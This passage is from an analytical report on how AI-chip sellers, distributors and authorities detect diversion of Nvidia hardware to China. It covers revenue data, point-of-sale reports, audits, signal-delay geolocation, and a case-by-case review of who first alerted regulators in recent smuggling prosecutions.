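The estimates serve investors, who want to know whether Nvidia depends on a few big buyers. Nvidia says that some indirect customers each account for 10% or more of its revenue, which is at least $9.6 billion in a quarter with revenue of $96.2 billion. If the Johor order brought Nvidia $30 million, it would be about 0.03% of that quarter's revenue, and an estimate could be off by that much and still be good enough for investors.

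Nvidia can sometimes identify even a company that only rents its chips, at least when the company is large. It estimates that one AI research company contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers.

The report also divides revenue by country:

| Headquarters of direct customer | Revenue, May–July 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | $60.1 billion |
| Taiwan | $27.0 billion |
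| China, including Hong Kong | $7.9 billion |
| Everywhere else | $1.3 billion |

These figures show where Nvidia's customers are based, and Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping destination may be elsewhere. If the vendor in the Johor example were Taiwanese, its 800 chips would count as sales to Taiwan. Treating the figures as a record of where the chips went would mean that Europe, the Gulf, Japan, India and Southeast Asia together received about 1% of them. In the note on *Segment Information* in its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers based in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe, which leaves about a quarter for the rest of the world.

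The Chinese figure, $7.9 billion, is also easy to misread. Nvidia said shipments to China of Hopper data-centre chips, the generation that includes the H200, made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. The rest probably includes chips for games and workstations, and hardware that server vendors based in China bought for customers abroad, so it is not evidence of smuggling.

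Nvidia used to group its revenue by billing location, the place where it sent the invoice. This made Singapore look like one of its largest markets, because multinational companies often pay for equipment through an office there. According to TrendForce, the Singaporean government said that less than 1% of Nvidia's sales involved products physically delivered to the country. The gap between billings and deliveries is mostly ordinary business. This helps smugglers, because billing one country and shipping to another will not look unusual to accounting staff.

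Nvidia knows far more about some customers because it helps to finance them. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee leases and power for a campus in Ohio that will house its hardware, with OpenAI as the tenant. The guarantees could reach $105 billion, which gives Nvidia a strong reason to know who occupies the campus. It has also begun to sign agreements with selected cloud companies in which it commits to rent computing power from them and may receive a share of the revenue when they rent it to others. This gives Nvidia a commercial reason to examine their rental income, although it could calculate its share without knowing who the renters are.

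Nvidia therefore knows most about end customers when its own money is at stake, and least when they place modest orders through other firms. Those orders are also becoming easier to overlook as its sales grow. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the following quarter, more than double that of a year earlier.

### What distributors report back

Distributors regularly send manufacturers point-of-sale data showing what each distributor sold, when, in what quantity and to whom. Some also report their stock and undelivered orders. Manufacturers use the data to pay rebates, divide sales commissions and plan production.

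In the Johor example, the Singaporean distributor would report selling 100 servers to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which is all the vendor needs to know to calculate a rebate. The form may have a space for the end customer, but the reseller has a good reason to leave it blank or write its own name. If the distributor or the vendor learned who the customer was, it could sell to that customer directly next time.

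The distributor reports to the server vendor, because it bought servers from the vendor and not chips from Nvidia. Nvidia will see the data only if the vendor passes it on, and the vendor may be as protective of its customers as the reseller is.

Even incomplete data can help detect diversion. For example, two resellers may give the same delivery address, or a reseller that normally sells ten servers a year may suddenly buy 100. A manufacturer can spot these signs by comparing its distributors' data, much as the vacuum-pump manufacturer compared enquiries. But the people who normally handle this data use it to pay rebates and would not be looking for signs of diversion.

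### Ordinary chips in Russian weapons

The most detailed evidence on what manufacturers do with such data concerns much cheaper chips. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. According to Army Technology, the four companies made more than 40% of nearly 2,500 components that investigators analysed in Russian weapons.

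Early in 2024, BIS gave each of the four companies customs data and asked it to compare the names with its own records. Those records covered direct customers, distributors' customers and, where available, buyers further down the chain. All four found buyers that might be diverting chips to Russia and took steps to end sales to them.

The manufacturers therefore already had the names but didn't know which ones mattered. They could have found out sooner, because commercial screening services already offered similar data. The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, had also used such data in a June 2023 report on chips in Russian weapons. Several banks then asked the institute whether its data could help them, but no chipmaker did. In June 2024 AMD ran a further search, found 11 more possible diverters and told BIS immediately. This was a supplier report, but AMD had started looking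 only after the government pushed it to.

Sellers never recorded the names of some end users. Texas Instruments apparently sold chips through its website without asking who would use them. When BIS asked about an individual who seemed to be buying for Russia, the company could give only the buyer's response to a tick-box, confirming that the purchase was not for military use.

The staff also looked at trace requests. When Ukrainian forces recover a weapon, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) identifies its chips and asks the manufacturer where they went. The four companies responded to these requests very differently. None of them audited the export controls of all its distributors every year.

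| Company | Response to trace requests | Audits of distributors' export controls, as of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Answered 23 requests, after three to four months | Part of every distributor audit, but not every distributor each year |
| Analog Devices | Had not engaged with CAR on 20 requests by March 2024 | As at AMD, with yearly audits of all distributors planned from fiscal 2025 |
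| Intel | Answered 31 requests, after 1 to 14 months | No routine audits |
| Texas Instruments | Over 100 requests since August 2022, no findings sent to CAR by July 2024 | No routine audits |

AMD's answers are a good indication of what a manufacturer can know. The company gave the date of manufacture and, for some products, the shipping date, the distributor and the intended end user. In one case, when CAR asked Intel about distributors, Intel referred it to the list on its public website.

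Texas Instruments also received an emailed tip in July 2023 about a customer of its largest distributor. The tip named product families and companies, and included photographs of boxes said to be bound for Russia. Texas Instruments investigated and blocked the customer, and so did the distributor. But Texas Instruments did not use its contractual right to audit the distributor, so it missed a chance to find out whether other customers were doing the same.

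Analog Devices made better use of its data. After reviewing its controls, it set up a team to search point-of-sale figures, customers' outstanding orders and stock levels for warning signs. The team blocked $66 million of sales in fiscal 2023, though some of those chips may not have been bound for Russia.

The subcommittee's comparison with customs data is better evidence than its export totals, because it identified particular buyers in the companies' own records. Subcommittee staff calculated that the four companies' exports to Kazakhstan in 2023 were more than 550 times those of 2021, but this may partly reflect a tiny starting figure. Over the same period, the companies' exports fell to China and Hong Kong, which other researchers consider Russia's two largest sources of chips.

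The findings apply only partly to AI chips. An ordinary chip may cost a few dollars, carry only a batch number and pass through several brokers before anyone uses it. An AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and has its own serial number, so its sellers can afford to track it and have less excuse for not doing so. Otherwise the problem is much the same, since both kinds of seller may depend on distributors for their customers' names and may collect data that nobody examines for diversion.

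By the time the staff published their findings, the companies had promised improvements. Texas Instruments had begun to work with CAR, Intel was reviewing new policies, and Analog Devices planned an outside assessment. AMD intended to check whether its distributors sold to the customers they named. Companies seldom publish the results of such audits, so it is hard to tell how much changed.

In December 2024 the subcommittee criticised the government. Blumenthal (2024), in *Blumenthal Letter to Secretary Raimondo*, blamed the gaps partly on BIS's decision not to compel chipmakers to include certain measures in their compliance programmes. In its second report, the subcommittee called the Commerce Department's efforts inadequate and said the department needed more money, according to Fortune (2024). The ownership checks that BIS introduced in November 2026 concern advanced chips, and makers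 of ordinary chips still largely decide for themselves how often to audit their distributors.

### Spot checks in Southeast Asia

In late 2024 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to find out how its products had reached China over the previous year. Nvidia then asked Dell and Supermicro to spot-check their customers in Southeast Asia. According to Fortune, the checks were meant to verify that customers still had the servers they had bought. The news site The Information reported the requests on 19 December, citing a person close to the department, and The Edge Malaysia carried a summary.

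Nvidia had good reason to pass the request on to the vendors, since they had the contracts and delivery addresses. But this meant each vendor was checking customers it presumably hoped to keep.

Five people involved in smuggling told The Information that they had so far evaded detection during Supermicro's inspections. Some customers had duplicated the serial numbers of their servers, so an inspector who only read labels could find every expected number on the wrong machines. A matching label is therefore weak evidence that the original server is still there. The five accounts don't show how often inspections fail, because they come only from people who weren't caught. In a later criminal case involving Supermicro, described in the next section, prosecutors also allege faked audits.

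A better inspection would start from the vendor's list of serial numbers. If a customer has diverted 10 of its 100 servers and the inspector asks to see 10 chosen at random from the list, the chance that at least one is missing is about 67%. If the customer has diverted half of its servers, the chance is above 99.9%. The inspector should also switch the servers on and read the identity stored in each chip, which is much harder to copy than a label.

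These odds depend on surprise. A customer given a week's notice can borrow machines, and an inspector who sees only the servers the customer chooses will learn very little. The vendor also needs a right to inspect, which is easier to get in the sales contract than to demand two years later. Even honest operators may object to an outsider interrupting equipment that their own customers are using.

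### Locating a chip by signal delay

An inspector could avoid the visit by checking a chip's location over a network. The inspector would need a computer, called a landmark, at a known place fairly close to where the chip should be. The landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.

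No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ c × (t − p) ÷ 2

Here d is the distance from the landmark, c is the speed of light (about 300 kilometres per millisecond), t is the total delay and p is the shortest time in which the chip could have signed the number. Dividing by two allows for the journey there and back.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets an answer from one of the Johor chips after 12 milliseconds, of which signing takes at least 2. The chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is outside mainland China. It is probably much closer than 1,500 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight.

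An operator can delay a chip's answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one in Johor. However, a bad connection can make a chip in Johor look as if it might be in Shenzhen. If its answer took 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 5,700 kilometres of the landmark, which includes both cities. This would not be evidence of diversion, and the inspector would have to try again or use a landmark closer to the chip. Sites near a border are harder to check because small errors matter more. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 kilometres from China, so an error of little more than a millisecond could change the conclusion.

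The random number stops the operator from replaying an old reply, and the signature stops another computer from answering in the chip's place. A smuggler could put a relay in Singapore, but it would have to forward the number to China and wait for the reply, so the delay would remain. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, because any computer in Singapore could then answer for the chip. It also requires a reliable list of which keys belong to which customer's chips.

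In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had demonstrated optional software that used signed data and network delay to estimate which country a chip was in. According to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, the software would come first to the newer Blackwell chips. In its announcement, Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for operators to monitor the health of their chips. Converge Digest (2026) reported that it became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, free to owners of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

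TechSpot describes a dashboard that includes the chips' physical location, but Nvidia claims less in its technical introduction to the released product. It writes that operators can view their chips by "compute zones", groups of machines enrolled at the same site, and does not claim that the software verifies location by signal delay. The signed checks confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. They run daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, get the monitoring but not the signed checks.

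The customer also has to install the software, and a smuggler won't. Many honest operators may not install it either, so its absence is only a weak warning sign. It would be a much stronger sign if the sales contract required the software, because the vendor would then have a reason to call the customer when a chip stopped reporting. Some bills in Congress would go further and require location checks.

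A working check would add evidence from after the sale, which no delivery document has. The paper record for Johor might show that 800 chips arrived in March. Daily signed answers from the chips, with measured delays, could show that 790 were still within range of Singapore in September, and the date the other 10 stopped answering. Those 10 might be broken, in a warehouse or in China, but someone would know which serial numbers to ask about. The check would not reveal whether a company in Hangzhou was using the other 790.

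### What companies may not share

Sometimes a company knows where the chips are but is not free to share that information. Distribution agreements commonly treat customer names and prices as confidential, and cloud companies often promise not to disclose who their tenants are. These clauses usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so a company can normally hand over records that BIS formally demands. The exception may not cover voluntary reports of a suspicion, and the company's lawyers will probably want to review the contract before it makes one.

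American exporters must keep their export records for five years and produce them when BIS asks. The government can therefore get a lot of information from a vendor in California if it knows what to ask for. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur is much harder to compel, and it holds the most important record in the Johor example.

Privacy law often allows companies to share business details about their customers if they leave out personal ones. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects information about identifiable people, so it covers a purchasing manager's name and direct telephone number but generally not a company's name or a server's serial number. However, a personal detail may be the only link between two front companies. European law allows transfers of personal data to foreign authorities in some circumstances, but checking whether those circumstances apply takes time.

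Secrecy laws can be much stricter. China's Data Security Law bars companies in the country from giving data stored there to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Switzerland's criminal code makes it an offence to disclose business secrets to a foreign authority. If a distributor's Shanghai subsidiary knows where a batch of servers ended up, its staff could break Chinese law by telling BIS.

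The table follows a chip from the factory to its user. Not every company has all the information listed, especially when a sale goes through several intermediaries.

| Tier | Data it may hold | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Contract manufacturer | Production batches, deliveries to board and server makers | Everyone after the first delivery |
| Chipmaker | Contracts with direct customers, chip serial numbers, estimates for large indirect customers, data from optional monitoring | Smaller buyers behind vendors and distributors |
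| Server vendor | Record of which chip is in which server, delivery address, end-user statement, installation and repair records, fault reports | The end user in an indirect sale, later resale or relocation |
| Distributor | Reseller's orders and payments, shipping address, point-of-sale data | The reseller's customers |
| Reseller | Direct dealings with the declared end user | Whether that customer is a front company, and what it does with the servers |
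| Data-centre operator | Location of the servers, power use, rental contracts, tenants' accounts | The real user, if a tenant rents the computing power out again |

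## Who raised the alarm in the AI chip cases?

In the main AI chip cases, the only company publicly known to have reported a customer is TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, which acted after an outside laboratory had found the evidence. An anonymous informant prompted the Singapore fraud case, and the US Commerce Department says it found Megaspeed through its own monitoring. In the American prosecutions, including the one against people linked to Supermicro, the published documents do not show who first alerted the government. Prosecutors must describe the alleged crime, but they seldom explain how they learned of it, and they may have an informant to protect.

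### TSMC and the Huawei chip

TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, in September 2020, when new American rules took effect. Four years later a TSMC chip turned up in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor that competes with Nvidia's. According to Reuters, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronic products apart to study them, found the chip and told TSMC before publishing anything. TSMC then notified the Commerce Department. The Financial Times reported in October 2024 that TSMC had told the department about a customer whose order resembled the Ascend 910B, wording that could give the impression that TSMC's own staff had recognised the design.

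TSMC also stopped supplying the customer, which Reuters identified as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. In November 2024 the department sent TSMC an "is informed" letter restricting shipments of advanced AI chips to China, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List. The listing came quickly, three months after the report, but many chips had already been shipped. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, later put the number that reached Huawei at more than two million.

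The laboratory TechInsights could see that TSMC had made a chip inside a Huawei product, but it could not tell who had ordered it. TSMC knew who had ordered every chip it made and had the full layout of each, but it had no record of where the chips went after delivery. Once TechInsights told TSMC what to look for, TSMC could search its orders for a match.

TSMC may have had an earlier chance to raise the alarm, because it had made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei before 2020. BIS tells sellers to be suspicious when a new customer wants something designed for a company on the Entity List, such as Huawei. However, the 910B was a newer design, and a chip designer like Sophgo had a believable reason to order AI chips. Only someone who had compared the layouts could say whether TSMC's engineers should have noticed the resemblance on their own.

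### Supermicro's holds and audits

Staff at Supermicro became suspicious on their own, but senior colleagues allegedly overrode them. On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three used a firm in Southeast Asia, identified only as Company-1, to order servers for buyers in China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in total in 2024 and 2025. The department says how much reached China only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when the amount was at least $510 million.

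Supermicro is not a defendant. It was told that Company-1 was the end user, and Company-1's executives and the defendants allegedly produced false records to support this. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, the compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as the orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped control what the auditors could access. He also allegedly helped produce false leases, which are easier to fake than power and cooling, so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

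In August 2025 Supermicro audited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. Prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China and the auditors were shown non-working replicas. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers while one auditor was away, staying with a buyer.

Even if all 2,107 servers had been real, they would have been far fewer than the roughly 6,000 that $2.5 billion buys at an assumed $400,000 each. This gap alone proves nothing, because the audit may have covered only one site or some of the orders, and Company-1 may have bought more servers afterwards. As with Megaspeed, an auditor would have noticed the gap only by comparing the count with total sales.

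Some of the same replicas reappeared in December 2025, when the Commerce Department came for an end-use check. EconoTimes reports that Sun allegedly answered the officials' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Cameras had recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas the day before. The department did not explain in its announcement who owned the cameras or when investigators got the footage.

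### What an insider does to an audit

The earlier calculation about spot checks assumed an honest inspector who chose the servers at random. Suppose p is the chance that such an inspection finds the diversion, and q is the chance that someone inside the vendor has compromised it. The chance of detection is then:

p × (1 − q)

If half of 100 servers are gone and the inspector picks 10 at random, the chance of picking at least one missing server is above 99.9%. But if there is a 20% chance that an insider has warned the customer or chosen the inspector, the chance of detection falls to about 80%. Checking all 100 servers would still leave it at about 80%, because a bigger sample improves only the chance of picking a missing server.

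Repeating the audit helps less when the same insider arranges every one. If the customer has diverted 10 of the 100 servers, one honest inspection has about a 67% chance of finding the diversion, and three separate honest inspections have about a 96% chance. If the same insider arranges all three, the chance falls to about 77%, because there is a 20% chance that all three are compromised. To reduce that risk, the vendor has to prevent anyone who gains from the sale from choosing the auditor, date or servers. This is difficult when a founder who sits on the board is lobbying for the customer.

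A compromised audit can also mislead a government. An official who asked whether anybody had checked Company-1 would learn that the manufacturer had counted more than 2,000 servers there, and would be more reassured than if nobody had looked. The December check was meant to be independent, but the officials allegedly saw the same replicas in a warehouse the buyer controlled. Switching the machines on would have exposed the replicas at once.

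*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, calls the case "a clear failure of industry self-policing". That describes the outcome fairly, but it leaves out the compliance team, which noticed the growing orders and stopped shipments. The alleged failure came afterwards, when managers with an interest in the sales could get the holds removed. If Supermicro had sent BIS a copy of each hold, the government would have had a supplier report that no one at the company could withdraw. There is no public sign that BIS received one.

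### Who alerted the government about Company-1?

The Justice Department credits an FBI investigation and mentions no tip. According to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, Supermicro said that prosecutors told it about the indictment on the day they unsealed it and that it had cooperated with investigators. The company was therefore helping at some point before March 2026, but it could have been answering a subpoena. The inquiry was probably well under way by the December check, since prosecutors filed a detailed indictment only three months later.

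Someone at the buyer might also have talked to investigators. Fortune (2026) quotes messages from the indictment in which an executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. "I'm very concerned Wally," the executive wrote. Liaw allegedly reassured the executive and kept asking about orders. In August 2025 a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of further arrests, and Liaw allegedly replied with crying faces and carried on. Investigators could have found these messages on a seized phone or received them from someone in the conversation.

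In the same messages, Liaw allegedly urged the buyer to move fast before 13 May 2025, probably because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect that week. Honest customers in Southeast Asia had the same reason to hurry, so the sudden growth in orders may have looked less alarming then than it does now.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts. Sun entered the plea on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*) and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). According to EconoTimes, Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, so a trial may yet reveal how the case began. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court.

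The scheme started around October 2023 according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), but around 2024 according to Freifeld. The charges therefore came roughly two years or a little more after the start, and seven months after the audit that counted the replicas.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The government's Operation Gatekeeper investigated a ring that bought Nvidia chips inside the United States. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Many of these chips never left the country, and Hsu never paid for some of them. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads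 guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that he paid about $53 million.

The Wire China identifies the seller as Lenovo, which is based in Beijing and North Carolina. Hsu first bought 60 boards, each able to hold eight H100 chips, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, when the buyer was really a company in Shenzhen. For his second order, of 300 boards for $55.6 million, he named an AI company in Thailand.

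Lenovo could not easily have discovered the buyer in Shenzhen, but Hao Global itself looked suspicious. According to Covering Katy, Hsu founded the company in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, and it used a vacant office suite. A company that orders millions of dollars' worth of AI chips after ten years of inactivity shows several of the red flags on the BIS list. Lenovo described the transactions as a standard domestic sale to a customer who had lied to it. That description fits the first order better than the second, for which Hsu had declared a foreign end user.

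No licensing officer saw either sale when it was made. FDD points out that buyers inside the United States can buy the chips freely and that the controls apply only to exports. The seller's questions were therefore the only check before the goods left its distribution centre. The first boards left North Carolina in November 2024 and reached Hong Kong through New York and Singapore.

In February 2025 BIS agents stopped the next shipment at Atlanta. This is the first sign of official suspicion in the case, and the court papers quoted by the Wire China include no reason for the stop. Agents may have had a tip or picked the shipment out of export records. Hsu then switched to warehouses around New York, where other members of the ring allegedly relabelled the chips before sending them abroad.

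The agents' next breakthrough is better documented. The Wire China says it is not clear who tipped them off about a warehouse in New Jersey. But *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn account, describes an interview on 10 May 2025 with a representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse. The representative told agents that 14 pallets were there and 26 more were on the way. An undercover agent visited two days later and found men covering Nvidia's labels. BIS eventually detained about $30 million worth of equipment.

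Erich Grunewald, a researcher on chip smuggling, told the Wire China that somebody had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart". Fox's account neither confirms nor rules this out. The representative may have called the authorities, but by then BIS had already stopped one of Hsu's shipments. Agents could have followed the records from Lenovo's distribution centre to the logistics company and asked for an interview. Another possible lead is that KEDT (2025) dates Hsu's arrest to May, though it doesn't give the day.

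Fox's affidavit is unusually informative about how many companies had seen part of the scheme:

| Company | What it could see | Contact with the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | A long-inactive buyer; different end users for two orders | Says it cooperated; no earlier report on record |
| Retailer in Massachusetts | Sales of Nvidia chips to a Singapore company | None recorded |
| Logistics company | Orders with no description of the goods; boxes marked "Nvidia" | Interviewed in May 2025; gave agents photographs and names |
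| Shipping company in New York | Repeated exports of "adapters" to Canada, directed from Hong Kong | Answered questions when agents visited on 16 May |
| IT company in Virginia | Chips stored in its office, with instructions to remove the labels | An employee told agents on 28 May |

The logistics company had good reason to be suspicious. Its orders listed only the number, weight and size of the pallets, though orders normally describe the contents. The representative had watched visiting "engineers" open boxes of Nvidia equipment at least once. The company had been handling Hsu's goods since mid-March, so it had perhaps eight weeks to report them before the interview. Freight companies rarely know the price or the declared end user, but they handle the boxes after the seller can no longer see them.

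The Virginia employee was an insider, but agents approached him first, probably because the smugglers had recruited staff from his company to inspect the detained chips. The ring had wired $1 million to get those chips back, believing that the undercover agent had stolen them. After agreeing to help, the employee told agents about a separate batch of 85 chips in the office, worth about $663,000. BIS tracked this batch to another warehouse, which agents then visited. The visit was short, but it warned the smugglers, who changed the paperwork and the freight company within days. BIS found the new booking in time and held the chips.

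Benlin Yuan, the head of the Virginia company, and Fanyue Gong, who allegedly organised the relabelling, pleaded not guilty. Hsu was arrested about six months after the first shipment, and the government made the case public about seven months later, in December 2025. Fox dates the start of the wider conspiracy to November 2023 or earlier.

### An anonymous tip in Singapore

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that Dell and Supermicro had supplied, in a case involving about $390 million. Prosecutors allege that the men lied to the suppliers about who would use the servers, once in 2023 and more than once in 2024. Singapore's home affairs and law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and that officials did not yet know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

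Shanmugam also said that Singapore had begun its own investigation after an anonymous tip. The informant could have worked for one of the suppliers, a competitor or the accused men's own firms. No public information connects the tip to Dell or Supermicro, though both had reason to complain because they are the alleged victims in the Singaporean charges.

The case also shows that a seller's questions can be useful even when the customer lies in reply. The two suppliers' end-user declarations did not stop the sales, but they put the buyer's statements in writing, and the alleged crime is making those statements. If the suppliers had not asked, there might have been no offence to charge in Singapore, whatever had happened to the servers.

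### Megaspeed and Apex Logistics

Megaspeed is the clearest example of a government noticing a customer before the seller reported it. The Commerce Department found the company through its own monitoring, and Nvidia stopped selling to it only in June 2025, after the department asked for sales records. By then Megaspeed had been buying Nvidia hardware for about two years, directly or through server vendors whose invoices would have shown its rapid growth.

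When The New York Times reported on the investigation in October 2025, Nvidia told the newspaper that it had looked into Megaspeed and found no reason to believe that chips were being diverted. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list four months earlier. The two positions are compatible, because a seller may drop a customer under government investigation without thinking the customer guilty. But an outsider who relied on the public statement would not have known that Nvidia had acted.

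Nvidia's inspections could not have settled the Megaspeed case, because Nvidia was looking for hardware, and part of the concern was who owned the company and who was using its computing power.

Former employees have also made allegations in the inquiry into Apex Logistics, a freight company. If their allegations prompted the inquiry, insiders started this case too. A freight company, like the New Jersey logistics firm, can give investigators evidence about where goods went that a chipmaker does not have. Former employees may know the company's practices in detail but may also have grievances against it, so investigators need shipping records to test what they say.

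### EarthMade and Janford

In the EarthMade case, the reseller itself is accused. Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in southern California, was arrested on 1 October 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) puts the servers' value at over $300 million. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that, from 2023 to 2024, Lui and others allegedly bought restricted servers, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore, and re-exported them to China. They allegedly gave false documents naming end users and destinations that did not need a licence.

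Between January and October 2024, two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million. Shipping companies do not normally need so many servers, so an honest reseller would have asked who the real customer was. But only EarthMade and its bank would have seen those payments. The server maker, which the department has not named, would have received an ordinary payment from an American reseller. Kovar notes that EarthMade's website offers many Supermicro-based servers and one from Dell, but that does not establish who supplied the servers in the indictment.

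One alleged order was for 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, sent from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. Malaysia may therefore have given US investigators their first lead, but the official could equally have been asking on their behalf. The FBI thanked partners in government and the private sector for their help, but this is weak evidence of a supplier report because the help could have been anything from a manufacturer's tip to a shipping company's files. The charges came about three years after the first alleged shipments.

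The Florida case involving Janford Realtor, the supposed property business, was smaller. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the group sent 400 older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and that agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200 chips. Janford received $3.89 million from China. Prosecutors announced charges against four people in November 2025, about a year after the first exports. One of the four ran an Alabama electronics company that allegedly supplied the chips. If the allegation is true, the seller was very unlikely to report the customer. The published accounts do not explain how agents learned of the later shipment.

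EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Allegedly, 74 of the servers entered China. The short article does not mention what led to the investigation.

### Counting who spoke first

The table covers the seven cases with enough public detail to compare. It leaves out Apex, the Keelung case and some smaller American prosecutions, including that of ALX Solutions.

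| Case | Scale | First known alert to an authority | Time from first shipment to charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and Sophgo | More than 2 million chips, by one estimate | TSMC, after TechInsights told it | Customer put on the Entity List three months after the report |
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion sold; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Unknown | Roughly two years or more |
| Gatekeeper | $160 million ordered | Unknown | About six months to the first arrest |
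| Singapore | $390 million | Anonymous informant | Up to about two years, counted from the alleged lies |
| Megaspeed | $4.6 billion bought | Commerce Department's own monitoring | No charges announced |
| EarthMade | Over $300 million | Unknown | About three years |
| Janford | 400 chips exported | Unknown | About a year |

One of the seven cases began with a supplier report, which an outside laboratory had prompted. One began with an anonymous tip and one with government monitoring, and the origin of the other four is unknown. Neither Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro nor any distributor is publicly known to have reported a customer unprompted in any of the seven. None clearly began with a journalist, although press reports made several public.

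The number of unprompted supplier reports could be anything from zero to five, since the anonymous informant and the four unknown sources might all have been sellers. Five is unlikely, because the accused include people who sold the chips in two of the cases and a founder of the vendor in a third. Even in those cases, an honest supplier further up the chain, or an employee who disagreed with the boss, could still have alerted BIS. The evidence is too thin to show that sellers never report, and none of it suggests that they often do.

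The dollar values are no better a guide to who is most vigilant. Dennis totals the values in four of the cases at about $974 million, but that sum combines diverted servers, attempted exports and, for Janford, payments received. It also counts only $510 million for Supermicro. If the full $2.5 billion were used instead, that case would be worth several times the other three combined, and how it began is unknown.

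As in the Pakistani cases, reports that quietly stopped a sale are especially likely to be missing from the public record. BIS has little reason to announce them, and a distributor doesn't want to publicize that smugglers tried to use it. By contrast, a case like Supermicro's becomes public because hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers got through. Counting only such cases would make even a good reporting system look bad.

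The prosecutions also cover a small part of the trade. Hsu's orders came to about 7,000 chips, while the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled to China in 2024 alone. Smugglers who used careless front companies or American warehouses were easier to catch than those who owned a working data centre abroad, so sellers may have had more warning signs to notice in these cases than in most.

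Finally, the cases are old by the time they become public. Most of the sales took place before BIS published its red flags for AI chips in May 2025, and all took place before the ownership checks of November 2026. If investigations continue to take one to three years, the first prosecutions to show whether those rules have made sellers more willing to report will probably not appear until late 2027 at the earliest.

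## Does it pay a seller to report a suspicious customer?

A seller that suspects a customer usually has a good financial reason to refuse the sale, but seldom has one to report the customer to the authorities. American law gives companies substantial credit for disclosing their own violations and much less for reporting someone else's.

### The price of an illegal sale

Suppose a seller can make an illegal sale worth V at a profit margin of m. With probability p the authorities find out, and they then fine the seller k times the value of the sale. If only the profit and the fine matter, the sale pays on average when:

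m > p × k

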